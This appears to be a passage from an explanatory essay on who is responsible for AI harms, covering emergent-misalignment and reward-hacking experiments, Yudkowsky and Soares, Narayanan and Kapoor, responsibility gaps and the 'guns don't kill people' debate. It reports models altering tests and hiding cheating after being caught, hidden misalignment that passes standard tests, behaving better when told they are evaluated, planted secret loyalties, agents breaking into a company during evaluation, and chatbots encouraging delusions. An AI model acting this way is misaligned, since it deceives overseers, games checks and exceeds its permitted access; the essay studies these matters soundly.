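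Betley and colleagues had earlier found no emergent misalignment in models trained to write insecure code for a computer security class. But when Dubiński and colleagues retested this with GPT-4.1, they found significant misalignment once the test questions mentioned an educational purpose, as the training requests had. The classroom framing had limited the misalignment to certain prompts rather than removing it.

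Their experiments used fine-tuning on fixed examples, which differs from the reinforcement learning in the Anthropic study. In versions closer to reinforcement learning, where the model learned from its own answers or from examples that included reasoning, the hidden misalignment was usually lower but didn't disappear. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tests prompts of the same type, such as "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity". It also reports that training on synthetic documents does not protect a model the way inoculation is supposed to.

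### Does it matter what the builder wanted?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that failures like these follow from how developers make AI systems. The second chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is titled "Grown, Not Crafted", and its companion web page, *Resources for Chapter 2*, describes AIs as "unlike traditional handcrafted software". An engineer can fix unwanted behavior in an ordinary program by changing the line responsible, but a model has no such line. Its developers can influence the result only through what they put into training.

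Yudkowsky and Soares argue that that isn't enough. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, from the online supplement to the book, they imagine two AIs. One deeply wants to be helpful. The other has stranger drives that happen to produce helpful behaviour under typical conditions, and would prefer other conditions if it could get them. Training scores only behaviour, so it cannot favour the AI the developers hoped for as long as the two behave alike. This extends the problem of the hats from a single concept to everything the system pursues. They compare it to human evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes, something people did reliably until they invented birth control.

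On this view, only unusual situations can reveal which AI a developer has made, and Yudkowsky and Soares find the evidence from those situations worrying. They cite Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic saw return the values that tests expected and alter tests during its evaluations. One user reported that the model apologised when he caught it, then cheated again in places that were harder to spot. They give most weight to the cases in which ChatGPT encouraged users' delusions during long conversations. ChatGPT describes such behaviour as harmful when asked about it in the abstract. So it encouraged delusions even though it had the relevant knowledge and the company plainly didn't want it to.

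These cases are good evidence that a developer's wishes don't determine how a model behaves, but weaker evidence that the model has hidden drives. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that ChatGPT may have trouble using its knowledge six hours into a conversation, which would be a failure of ability rather than a competing goal. They say "we can only speculate" about the cause, and they doubt that lessons from present models will transfer directly to much more capable ones.

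The argument also has a gap. Many possible goals may fit the same training scores, but that doesn't make them equally likely. According to Shah, Varma and colleagues, the solution a system learns depends partly on chance and partly on the learning method's built-in tendencies. We can't conclude that the system will probably have a strange goal without knowing what those tendencies favour. In at least one case they favoured what the developers wanted, since the benefit of training on Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI extended to situations the documents hadn't covered. That experiment is limited evidence about highly capable agents, but it counts against the idea that training affects behaviour only in the situations it includes.

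Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose own AI work has been accused of threatening to destroy the world, complain that the book offers "vague theoretical arguments, illustrated through lengthy parables and analogies" instead of evidence. That is a fair criticism of the claim that everyone will die, but it has less force against the narrower claim about builders' intentions, which the reward-hacking experiments support. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review in Understanding AI, argues that the book's weakest claim is that a superhuman system would become powerful enough to kill everyone. In the reviewer's view, the book badly underestimates how easy it will be for humans to keep control.

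### The reply from normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop that idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that a system can work as designed and still act against its developer's intent, because nobody can specify an objective completely. They also cite a well-known agent in a boat-racing game that circled one area forever, hitting the same targets for points and never finishing the race. They say that reinforcement learning on one objective over a long period is notorious for this, but they dispute that such failures will lead to catastrophe.

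Their main argument is that organisations trust a system with consequential jobs only after it has done well in less important ones, so a system that takes its instructions too literally should fail early and visibly. For example, if a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They expect agents trained on a single crude objective to be more ineffective than dangerous in the open-ended real world.

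Some systems might behave well during testing and badly later. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as an important engineering problem. Developers can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to help detect deception. Most of the protection should come from outside the model, through what Narayanan and Kapoor call downstream defences, such as email filters, secure infrastructure and rules about who may approve a payment. These defences work against human attackers and would also work against a misaligned system.

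They therefore call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that we don't yet know whether the true risk is zero and that further research could tell us, not that the risk is negligible. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the earth, until more measurements settled the question. Because they explicitly set aside everyday misalignment, such as toxic chatbot replies, their argument is no reason to doubt that a training objective can cause ordinary harm.

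Much therefore depends on whether the failures show up in early tests. The paperclip robot would fail its first errand, but laboratory results show that a misaligned model can pass the standard tests. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture in which 20% of the examples were insecure code and the rest were helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python code. Fine-tuning on 10,000 good examples after the insecure code also left a model that could pass the standard questions and fail the ones with code-like formatting.

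Golechha and colleagues found tentative evidence that one of their cheating models misbehaved less when a prompt mentioned that it was in an evaluation. Mentioning the evaluation reduced misbehavior more than telling the model to act ethically did. They tested only two models, with small samples, and have little confidence in the result.

A sceptic could object that these experiments are contrived. Golechha and colleagues planted the cheats themselves, and either described them to the models or trained the models on documents solely about the cheats. They skipped several stages that a company would normally include, and usually tested each model just after its cheating had peaked. Dubiński and colleagues call their own setup "small-scale and artificial". The Anthropic study is arguably more realistic because it used production training tasks, but its researchers also made sure that the model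 knew about the cheats. These experiments can show that learning to cheat sometimes changes a model's behaviour elsewhere, but not how often that happens in a commercial product, and the large differences between models are a reason to distrust any single rate.

The complaint is weaker against reward hacking, since Anthropic saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheat on tests in its ordinary evaluations and users saw it afterwards. Testing also does not always keep the damage small. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Such an event does not undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's case for downstream defences and may even strengthen it, but it seems to weaken their expectation that systems will fail safely before they matter.

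Still, the hidden misalignment in these experiments appeared when test questions resembled the training data. Dubiński and colleagues could write such questions because they knew what that data looked like. A developer can do the same with its own training data and scoring programs, but an outside tester who has seen neither would have to guess which questions to ask.

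## How much of the harm comes from what developers choose?

The developer picked the training data and wrote the scoring programs, so an outside tester has to guess. For some critics, those choices are enough to make "the training did it" an evasion. Axios' *AI's colossal puppet show* (2023) asks readers to stop saying that AI did or made anything, and to picture a big puppet whose only goals and capabilities are those that people give it. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, the philosopher of technology Jan Wasserziehr objects to public figures who imply that an AI system is responsible for what it produces. He regards AI as a tool built by people with interests, often corporate ones, who can dodge responsibility more easily the more we treat the tool as human.

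The view can be put as an argument in four steps:

1. People choose the data, the training objective, the tests and the release date.
2. Training is therefore something developers do.
3. People are responsible for the results of what they do.
4. So developers are responsible for the results of training.

The first step is mostly true. In the story of the heater, the AI company chose its sources of text and the raters' instructions, but including a forum isn't the same as choosing the thread about burning smells. The shop, not the AI company, left out the recall list. The second step seems right, and it is enough to reject the crudest form of the excuse. If a restaurant's customers fall ill, the owner can't blame the cooking, because her staff do the cooking.

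The third step is the doubtful one. Axios concedes that the strings aren't always visible, and that even developers can't always find the connection between what they intended and what the system does. That greatly weakens the comparison with a puppeteer, who knows which arm will move when he pulls a string. The researchers who rewarded models for passing coding tests didn't direct them to frame a colleague, but some of the models did that too. Axios suggests that companies like to give the impression that AI has a mind of its own because it hides their failure to understand their products. That may be so, but failing to understand a product is a different fault from directing what it does.

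### The data or the people who gathered it

AI researchers had an early version of this dispute in June 2020. Researchers at Duke University had released PULSE, a program that turns a blurred photograph of a face into a sharp one. It uses an existing image generator, StyleGAN, to find a face that matches the blurred photograph when shrunk, because it can't recover the original face. PULSE turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a sharp image of a white man. A professor at Penn State tweeted that the image showed the dangers of bias in AI, and Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that machine-learning systems "are biased when data is biased" (Synced, 2020). In tweets collected by The Gradient, LeCun explained that the network had learned from photographs of mainly white people, and that the same system would make everyone look African if it were trained on pictures from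 Senegal.

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, answered, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." In a talk quoted by Last Week in AI, she said that fairness is about society as well as data sets and mathematics, and that engineers can't ignore that. LeCun replied that he had never meant data was the only cause. He listed others, including the model's architecture, its objective and how people deploy it, but still thought data was the main cause in modern systems.

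Some evidence supports LeCun's view of the cause. *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that PULSE's creators also blamed unbalanced data, and that when they trained the system on a more diverse set, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79% to 90%. But according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the artist Mario Klingemann kept the same StyleGAN model, started the search from different random points, and got more non-white faces from the same blurred picture of Obama. Since a different search could also have changed the result, both the data and the algorithm seem to pass the but-for test.

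Even if LeCun was entirely right about the cause, that wouldn't clear the developers of responsibility, because someone chose the photographs. Charles Isbell, a computer scientist, objected that LeCun's framing "moves responsibility away from the designer of an algorithm". LeCun proposed making each category of example appear equally often during training, which another researcher pointed out is also an algorithmic choice. Much of the disagreement arose because LeCun was mostly explaining why the program produced a white face, while Gebru was asking why a whole field kept producing programs like it.

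### Can anyone answer for what nobody could predict?

PULSE's creators could have found its problem by testing it on a few photographs. The puppet argument is much weaker when no reasonable test would have revealed the harm. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines create a growing class of cases in which we can't justly hold anyone responsible for what a machine does.

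He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary product, the operating instructions pass control from the maker to the user. A woman who burns down her house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to do that.

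Matthias thinks learning machines upset this arrangement. He imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and someone loses a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this because the system had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. It also couldn't have removed all such errors in advance, because the system learns by trial and error. The programmer has turned from a "coder" into a "creator of software organisms". Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face harms for which the traditional rules make nobody responsible.

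Unlike the lift, which keeps learning in the building, most current chatbots have weights that stay fixed until the company updates them. The developer can therefore test the same model that customers will use. Tests still miss problems, but the developer has more control than the lift's manufacturer.

Matthias's account of prediction has a more general problem. In a footnote, he dismisses the possibility that makers can predict errors statistically, because a statistic is no guarantee against errors. But people are often to blame for risks without knowing who will suffer, as drunk drivers are. Suppose the developer of the shop's model finds dangerous reassurance in one reply out of 100,000, and the model answers a million questions a month. The developer can't tell which customers will get bad advice, but it should expect about ten of them every month. Matthias grants in another footnote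 that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such lifts if it doesn't properly warn buyers of the dangers. He treats this as a separate point, but it is close to the main one for the puppet argument, because releasing a model is one of the choices developers make.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) make a similar argument about self-driving cars in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. A manager who puts a car on public roads, knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough, can be to blame for that decision even if the particular crash was unforeseeable. They are more hesitant to blame the technology's developers, because developers have less power over such decisions. This is a reason to look first at whoever approved the release, and then at the engineers.

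However, they think the gap is real. It can arise without a machine that learns, in any organisation where so many people contribute to a result that each has a fair excuse. Philosophers call this "the problem of many hands". A car crash may involve a driver, a carmaker, two software companies, other drivers whose trips supplied the data, and the agencies that set standards and issue licences. If all of them can regularly avoid blame, they have less reason to be careful.

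Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also separate blame from other kinds of responsibility. People may owe each other explanations for what they did, public bodies owe explanations to citizens, and designers have a duty to try to prevent harm. An AI company could therefore be blameless for a fire that resulted from its chatbot's advice and still do wrong by refusing to explain how the chatbot came to give it.

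Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but don't consider them a serious problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Simpson and Müller's argument that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and that society finds this acceptable. Simpson and Müller think the same can hold for AI if the risk is as low as technology allows and nobody bears an unfair share of it. *Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies* (2025) likewise argues that AI does not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

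The comparison with bridges depends on knowing which precautions are reasonable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that people disagree about this for AI. They also worry about who decides, because engineers may honestly believe they did all that anyone could expect while a well-informed outsider disagrees. In medical negligence cases, courts have been moving away from relying only on other doctors' opinions, partly because those opinions can reflect the profession's interests.

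What counts as unpredictable also changes over time. Before February 2025, a developer that had fine-tuned a model on insecure code could reasonably have been surprised to see it recommend hiring a hitman. Since Betley and colleagues released their results, a developer that does the same without checking for such behavior has much less excuse. Matthias's responsibility gap is therefore most plausible for failures that nobody has seen before. How much this narrows the gap depends on whether new models mostly repeat known failures or keep producing new ones.

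### Deliberate harm, recklessness and negligence

If a developer could have foreseen the harm, its fault depends on what it wanted and what it knew. A commenter on the online forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggests borrowing a scale from law that places *recklessness*, or knowingly risking harm, between causing harm as a known side effect and negligence.

The clearest example of deliberate harm would be training an AI system that seems to serve everyone but secretly serves one person or faction. In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analysed this as one way a small group could use AI to seize power. They were warning about a possibility, not reporting a known case. Laboratory results suggest that such a hidden loyalty might be hard to find. Dubiński and colleagues produced models that passed the standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled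 the training data. This was a side effect in their experiments, and someone could try to produce it on purpose. Comparing the system to a puppet would then be accurate, because a person would have chosen its behaviour as well as its training.

A developer is reckless if it releases a system despite warnings, as the invented developer in Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking case did. Uber's decision to switch off the emergency brake is a similar real example, though people disagree about how to describe it. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* says that the Uber crash could partly count as an accident because the engineers showed some incompetence. A commenter found it hard to imagine that the engineers hadn't realised the cars would be less safe. If the commenter is right, the decision was worse than incompetent.

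PULSE is a fair example of ordinary negligence. There is no sign that its creators wanted it to turn black faces white, or that anyone had warned them. But Deborah Raji, an AI accountability researcher, told The Verge that "the negligence of not testing for this situation is astounding", given that people of colour exist. PULSE was a research program rather than a product, so its creators perhaps owed the public less testing than a company would, but this test would have taken almost no effort.

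Better tests would have helped the creators of PULSE, but they would do little about a company that already has alarming results and ignores them, and a developer that has planted a hidden loyalty will not want the tests to work. Treating them all as the people holding the strings, as the puppet argument does, obscures this practical difference.

### Is misalignment an accident?

In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, David Krueger says he thinks the terms "accident" and "misuse" hide recklessness. He is mainly concerned with existential risk, or "x-risk", the risk that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. He argues that "accident" makes such a disaster sound unpredictable, when it would come from an obvious risk that people hadn't taken seriously enough. "Misuse" suggests a villain who set out to destroy the world. Hardly anyone wants to do that,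 but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. He expects reckless and negligent deployment by default, as with any unregulated technology that can harm third parties.

Several people replied that "accident" doesn't excuse anyone. John Wentworth, a researcher, said the word makes him think of industrial accidents, which usually involve an obvious risk that nobody dealt with. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah thinks the word "structural" is what suggests that nobody in particular was in the wrong. Steven Byrnes gave the example of a driver who shuts his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and "accidentally" drives into an IKEA.

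Krueger called Shah's point a good one, but insisted that a "known side-effect is not an accident". He also worried that if people think of AI disasters as accidents, they may conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push every developer to be less careful.

*Proposal*, a post that recommends the phrase "accident risk", draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same word. It compares AI to heavy machinery, where neither a designer's good intentions nor one expert's brilliant safety plan is enough, and society also insists on risk management. If people understand "accident" this way, the word makes regulation seem appropriate. One commenter liked the proposal but could see why some people who work on AI safety might not, because an accident implies a departure from a safe normal course, whereas with AI the bad outcome may be what happens unless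 someone prevents it.

Byrnes acknowledged that much of this disagreement is about how English speakers hear a word. But he defended the underlying distinction between an AI that does what its designers wanted and one that does something they never wanted. In his experience, newcomers keep assuming that people who worry about AI are worried about the first kind. Krueger replied that even this distinction is less clear than it looks, because intentions are incomplete. Byrnes had described a war in which two countries use advanced AI to try to win, and everyone dies in the crossfire. The generals wanted their systems to fight, but it would be odd to say they intended everyone to die. Byrnes agreed that neither "accident" nor "misuse" fits that case, though he considered such cases less central than Krueger did.

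Krueger seems right that "accident" and "misuse" are poor categories, since a reckless release doesn't fit well in either. But his critics are right that dropping the word "accident" wouldn't by itself make anyone more careful. It is clearer to ask separately whether the developer wanted the result, what it knew, and what pressures led it to go ahead.

### Decent developers under pressure

Structural risk concerns the pressure to go ahead, and Krueger thinks it accounts for most of the existential danger from AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche. It may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving, because if one event hadn't done it, another would have. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables meant that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all.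 On one interpretation, this helped to spread a war that came largely from defensive decisions, although the trains worked as designed and nobody needed to misuse them. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

An invented example shows how the same thing could happen between AI companies. Two companies compete for £100 million of sales. Each can test its product thoroughly or rush it out. If they make the same choice, they split the sales equally, but if only one rushes, it takes £80 million. A rushed product leads to an average of 70p of harm for every £1 of sales. The company pays 10p of that and the public bears the other 60p. A tested product does no harm.

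| What the companies do | Company A keeps | Company B keeps | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | £50m | £50m | £0 |
| A rushes, B tests | £72m | £20m | £56m |
| Both rush | £45m | £45m | £70m |

Each company does better by rushing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer the first row to the last. Suppose both are rushing, and B's managers consider testing because they are worried about the harm. Testing would cost B £25 million and reduce total harm by only a fifth, because most of B's customers would move to A's rushed product. Even well-meaning managers could decide that this isn't worth it.

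The example also shows why the but-for test works badly here. When both companies rush, B's product does £35 million of harm, but only £14 million of harm would disappear if B alone behaved better. The same is true of A. That leaves £42 million of the £70 million total that neither company could have prevented by itself. Each can truthfully say that most of the harm from its product would have happened anyway, but both are still at fault. They were under pressure, but they were also reckless, because they knew the risk and took it for money. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* accordingly treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, not a separate type. One can also ask about the incentives behind an accident or misuse, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is "structural".

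Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose changing the incentives for every company at once. Suppose a law made each company pay the full 70p. If its rival tested, a company would keep £24 million by rushing and £50 million by testing. If its rival rushed, it would keep £15 million by rushing and £20 million by testing. Testing would earn more in either case, so managers wouldn't need to be unusually conscientious to choose it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the biggest obstacle within a country is that regulators lack resources and competence.

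The problem is harder between countries, since no legitimate authority can impose such a rule on them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a policymaker who knew that autonomous weapons carry a serious risk of accidents. He thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". If the adversaries reason the same way, suspicion alone on either side could lead both to build weapons that neither wanted.

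## Does "guns don't kill people" hold for AI?

Developers' choices matter much less if an AI system, like a gun, does nothing until someone uses it. The blame for any harm would then fall on whoever misused the system. After several reports of people misusing AI, Fortune (2025) remarked that the debate over whether AI is "just a tool" is the same one Americans have long had about guns. Philosophers disagree about whether the slogan from that debate, "guns don't kill people", is true even of guns.

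### The slogan as an argument

"Guns don't kill people, people kill people" dates to at least the 1910s, when New York passed the Sullivan Act, a gun control law. The National Rifle Association, an American gun-rights group, popularised the slogan in the second half of the twentieth century, and it was on bumper stickers by the 1970s. Politicians still use versions of it after mass shootings. In 2019, after shootings in El Paso and Dayton, President Trump said that mental illness and hatred pulled the trigger, not the gun.

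The slogan has no stated conclusion, but people mostly use it to argue against gun control. Written out in full, the argument might run as follows:

1. A gun does nothing until a person fires it.
2. That person decides whether to kill, and the gun only carries out the decision.
3. Someone who has decided to kill would find another weapon if there were no gun.
4. So the person is responsible for the death, and the gun makes no real difference to it.
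5. So the law should deal with dangerous people and leave guns alone.

The first step is true apart from rare malfunctions. The third is a claim about what would have happened without the gun, so it depends on evidence. Research by the criminologist Marvin Wolfgang in 1958 gave it some support, and his idea that killers would substitute one weapon for another remained influential until the early 1990s. But in 2018 Anthony Braga and Philip Cook found that a gun's calibre affects whether a shooting is fatal. If calibre makes a difference, the choice between a gun and a knife presumably does too.

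The final step would be doubtful even if all the others were true. Cars seldom hurt anyone without a driver, but nobody concludes that the law should ignore how manufacturers build them. Dennis Henigan, a gun-control advocate, therefore calls the slogan both true and irrelevant. Even when a driver is entirely to blame for a crash, a better seat belt can prevent injuries.

### Which people?

The "people" in the slogan are those who fire guns, which leaves out the company that made the gun and the shop that sold it. New Global Politics' *Why Guns are More than Neutral Objects* calls the slogan a convenient "shield" for the gun industry, and an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) notes that the idea behind it seems to absolve inventors and engineers. Applied strictly to AI, the slogan puts the blame on users and none on the developers or the system. In the heater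 story, the user was the woman whose kitchen burned, and she had only asked whether the smell was normal.

Many people who call AI a tool would not put the blame on its users. The puppet argument treats an AI system as an instrument but blames the developers who hold the strings. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) object to blaming individual users. They compare fans who criticised Taylor Swift for allegedly using AI in a music video to people who attacked the climate activist Greta Thunberg for using plastic bottles. In their view, moralising about what individuals do with AI deflects responsibility from corporations and governments. People who agree that AI is a tool can therefore still disagree about whether to blame its developer, its deployer or its user.

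Someone could rescue the slogan by widening "people" to include developers and regulators. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a similar argument from statements in the press and calls it the Argument from Human Frailty. Its premise is that AI can threaten humanity's survival only in combination with human failings, such as recklessness, ignorance or malice. The conclusion is that we can reduce the danger by dealing with those failings, which we have good reason to do anyway, and so have little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligent AI takes over.

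Swoboda and colleagues agree that dealing with human failings would reduce many serious risks, but they doubt the premise. Researchers who don't know of each other could each do reasonable work that becomes dangerous when someone combines it. If poor coordination also counts as a human failing, the premise becomes trivially true, because every harm from any technology then comes from a human failing if one traces the decisions back far enough. Swoboda and colleagues also question whether people can overcome their failings well enough, since Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the field's leading figures, disagree so widely about the risk that at least one of them must be badly wrong.

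If the "people" in "people kill people" are an AI system's users, the slogan is a definite claim about AI, which may be false. If they are everyone who had a hand in the system, the slogan is almost always true, but it gives no reason to regulate users instead of developers.

### Can an object have values?

The slogan is an instance of what philosophers call the *value-neutrality thesis*, the idea that technologies are neither good nor bad in themselves and only their uses are. Simon Fraser University's *On Guns and other Devices* describes this as the view most people hold. Opponents of the thesis think that a technology can affect people's values and way of life, so that a society where guns circulate freely differs from one that strictly controls them.

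Most philosophers of technology reject the claim that technology is value-neutral, and Heyndels, who has written on the dispute, finds few explicit defences of it. The clear exception is Joseph Pitt's *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"; Values in and/or Around Technologies* (2014). Boaz Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021) reduces Pitt's case to two premises. The first is that if an object contains values in any interesting sense, we must be able to identify them from the object. The second is that we can't identify them that way. It follows that objects contain values only in a trivial sense, if at all.

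Pitt was responding to a well-known example from Langdon Winner. In 1980 Winner claimed that the planner Robert Moses had deliberately built the bridges over Long Island's parkways too low for buses, which kept out black New Yorkers who relied on public transport to reach the beaches. Historians dispute the story, and Miller accepts it only for the sake of argument. If it is true, a racist policy was built into the bridges, and nobody had to stand at the roadside to enforce it.

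Winner's example challenges the second premise, that we can't identify values from an object. Pitt replies by imagining a blueprint of one of the bridges and asking where the value appears on it. One number gives the bridge's height and another the roadbed's depth, and neither looks more like a value than the other.

Miller disputes both premises. He argues against the first that values built into objects are often effective because people don't notice them. Bars that divide a city bench into separate seats keep homeless people from sleeping on it, and many passers-by never wonder what the bars are for. He answers the second premise with a test. An object embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, if it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and if nothing else could reasonably justify those features. Someone who investigates why the bridges are so low and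 finds no engineering reason has learned something about their purpose. Miller also cites Eric Katz's study of the furnaces in Nazi death camps, which are hard to describe as neutral objects that people misused, because they had extra chambers to burn bodies faster and did not keep one person's ashes apart from another's.

Pitt's fallback argument is that a ceiling reflects its engineers' values, since they must weigh money against safety when choosing it, but only in the way that every human decision does. Miller answers that objects outlast the decisions behind them. Public opinion and the law turned against segregation, but the bridges stayed the same height, and a bridge is much harder to change than a rule.

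The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek disputes the slogan's assumption that a person decides and the gun only carries out the decision. In a passage Miller quotes, he argues that holding a gun makes someone a potential gunman and their opponent a potential victim, so we should locate agency in the person and the gun together. An essay from Santa Clara University similarly argues that a gun doesn't compel anyone to kill, but that having one can incline people to act in certain ways.

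Miller is sympathetic but worries that this relies on subjective experience. He carried an M-16 for about three years of non-combat military service, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx, wrote that carrying a gun as a teenager was like becoming a superhero, and that he knew he would eventually pull the trigger. These accounts show that a gun can change its owner's decisions, but not how often it does.

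Pitt's demand to be shown the value may be easier to meet for an AI model than for a bridge. Wang and colleagues could point to the "toxic persona" feature inside GPT-4o, and their steering experiment showed that it affected the model's behaviour. Pitt could object that the feature is not a value. According to Miller, Pitt defines a value as an endorsement that motivates our actions, and nobody has shown that GPT-4o endorses anything. But the experiment does show that two versions of a model can differ in how dangerous they are before anyone uses them.

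Miller's own test gives different results for different AI products. Suppose a company sells an app that turns ordinary photographs of women into fake nudes. It trains the model on pairs of clothed and unclothed pictures and sets the app to keep each face recognisable. The company would struggle to name another purpose that justifies this combination. By contrast, a general-purpose model can write emails, recipes and computer code, and almost all of its abilities have a respectable use. In this respect it is closer to neutral than a gun, which is designed to fire bullets.

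### A laptop or an aeroplane?

The computer scientist Andrew Ng applies the value-neutrality thesis to AI in *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"* (2025), a letter he wrote during an international AI summit in Paris. He thinks talking about "AI safety" is as odd as talking about "laptop safety". People can do good or irresponsible things with a laptop, but the laptop is neither safe nor unsafe, and he thinks the same is true of AI. He wants to eliminate harmful applications, including deepfake pornography and unsafe medical diagnoses, and proposes that people talk about "responsible AI" instead of "AI safety".

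Ng's view differs from the gun slogan because he says that *we* have a responsibility not to build harmful applications, so people who build them can be at fault as well as users. In the heater case, he could blame the shop that put a chatbot in front of customers without a list of recalled products. He seems to clear the company that trained the underlying model.

Ng also admits an exception. An unsafe aeroplane is likely to have an accident even with a skilled and attentive pilot, and the fault is then in how it was built. He says the same of cars, blenders and dialysis machines. So his argument depends on whether an AI model is more like a laptop or an aeroplane, and at least some models are clearly like the unsafe aeroplane. A user who complained about her husband to Betley and colleagues' insecure-code model got a reply suggesting a hitman, although she had used the model carefully.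 Most commercial models are nothing like this one, as Ng could point out, but then their safety depends on how the developers trained them.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a more precise argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that persuades someone to open a harmful link or attachment. In their own small tests, they found that language models can write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But the text of such an email is usually harmless. It might tell an employee that a project has an urgent deadline and ask her to click on a link. The harm is in the linked page, which the model is not given, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

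They think the same is true of many other kinds of misuse. Most of what a bioterrorist would ask a model concerns ordinary biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to guarantee that it never helped one. Someone spreading disinformation could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself. They therefore prefer downstream defences, which for phishing are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

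This is the best case for the slogan because it explains why the tool can't be at fault: it lacks the information that separates a good use from a bad one. However, the essay's title is stronger than its argument supports. Safety is sometimes a property of the model, at least in the sense that changing the model can be the best way to prevent a harm. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and want models to refuse such requests. They also say that their argument is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking. They treat bad medical or legal advice as a separate problem, for which it does make sense to study the model. The chatbot's advice about the heater was a failure of that kind.

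The argument also assumes that the model has information about only a small part of the scheme. An agent that picks the victims, writes the emails, builds the fake page and collects the passwords has information about nearly all of it. A careful criminal could still divide the work among several accounts so that no single agent has enough context to refuse. But that takes more effort, so a model that refuses the complete job still makes the scheme harder to carry out.

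Narayanan and Kapoor also ask how much a model adds to the harm people could already do without it, which they call its *marginal risk*. The equivalent question about guns is whether a killer would have found another weapon. With colleagues, they judged the marginal risk of openly released models to be low for finding software vulnerabilities but substantial for making sexual images of people who had not consented. That assessment appears to date from early 2024, and the marginal risk for any task can change as models improve.

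A determined fraudster can still do more harm with a model than without one, as an invented example shows. Suppose he can write 100 tailored emails a day by hand, and one recipient in a hundred loses money. With a model he sends 5,000 a day with the same success rate, so he has 50 victims instead of one. He would have been a fraudster anyway, and he is to blame for all 50, but 49 of them would have kept their money if he hadn't had the model. An email filter that caught nine messages in ten would reduce the number from 50 to five, whether he or the model wrote them, so the example also supports defences outside the model.

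### Harari's knife

In a speech at Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI is an agent rather than a tool. A knife's owner decides whether to cut salad or murder someone with it, he said, but AI is "a knife that can decide by itself" which of the two to do, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). If he is right, the slogan fails at its first two steps, because AI can act without a person deciding what it does.

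In the discussion after the speech, in the World Economic Forum's video *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), Harari compared AI to the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries of medieval legend. A British king hired them to fight the Picts and the Scots. They won, saw that the country was rich and its people weak, and took it over. Harari thinks leaders understand that human mercenaries may rebel, but assume an AI they use in war will stay a tool.

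Several people would object to calling AI an agent in this sense. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), an article in *Science*, questions debating large models as if they were autonomous agents. In Texas A&M University's *The ethics of AI* (2025), the philosopher Martin Peterson says AI can mimic human decisions but can't make truly moral choices. He regards it as a tool that people can align with values such as fairness and safety.

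Peterson is probably right that we can't blame present systems, but this does little to support the slogan, because an action can be outside the user's control without being a moral choice. In Carro and Lagnado's second bank case, the user asked only for money and did not choose hacking as the method. As the IEET essay points out, an autonomous weapon that selects its own targets raises the same difficulty, and the slogan fits it badly even if the weapon has no conscience.

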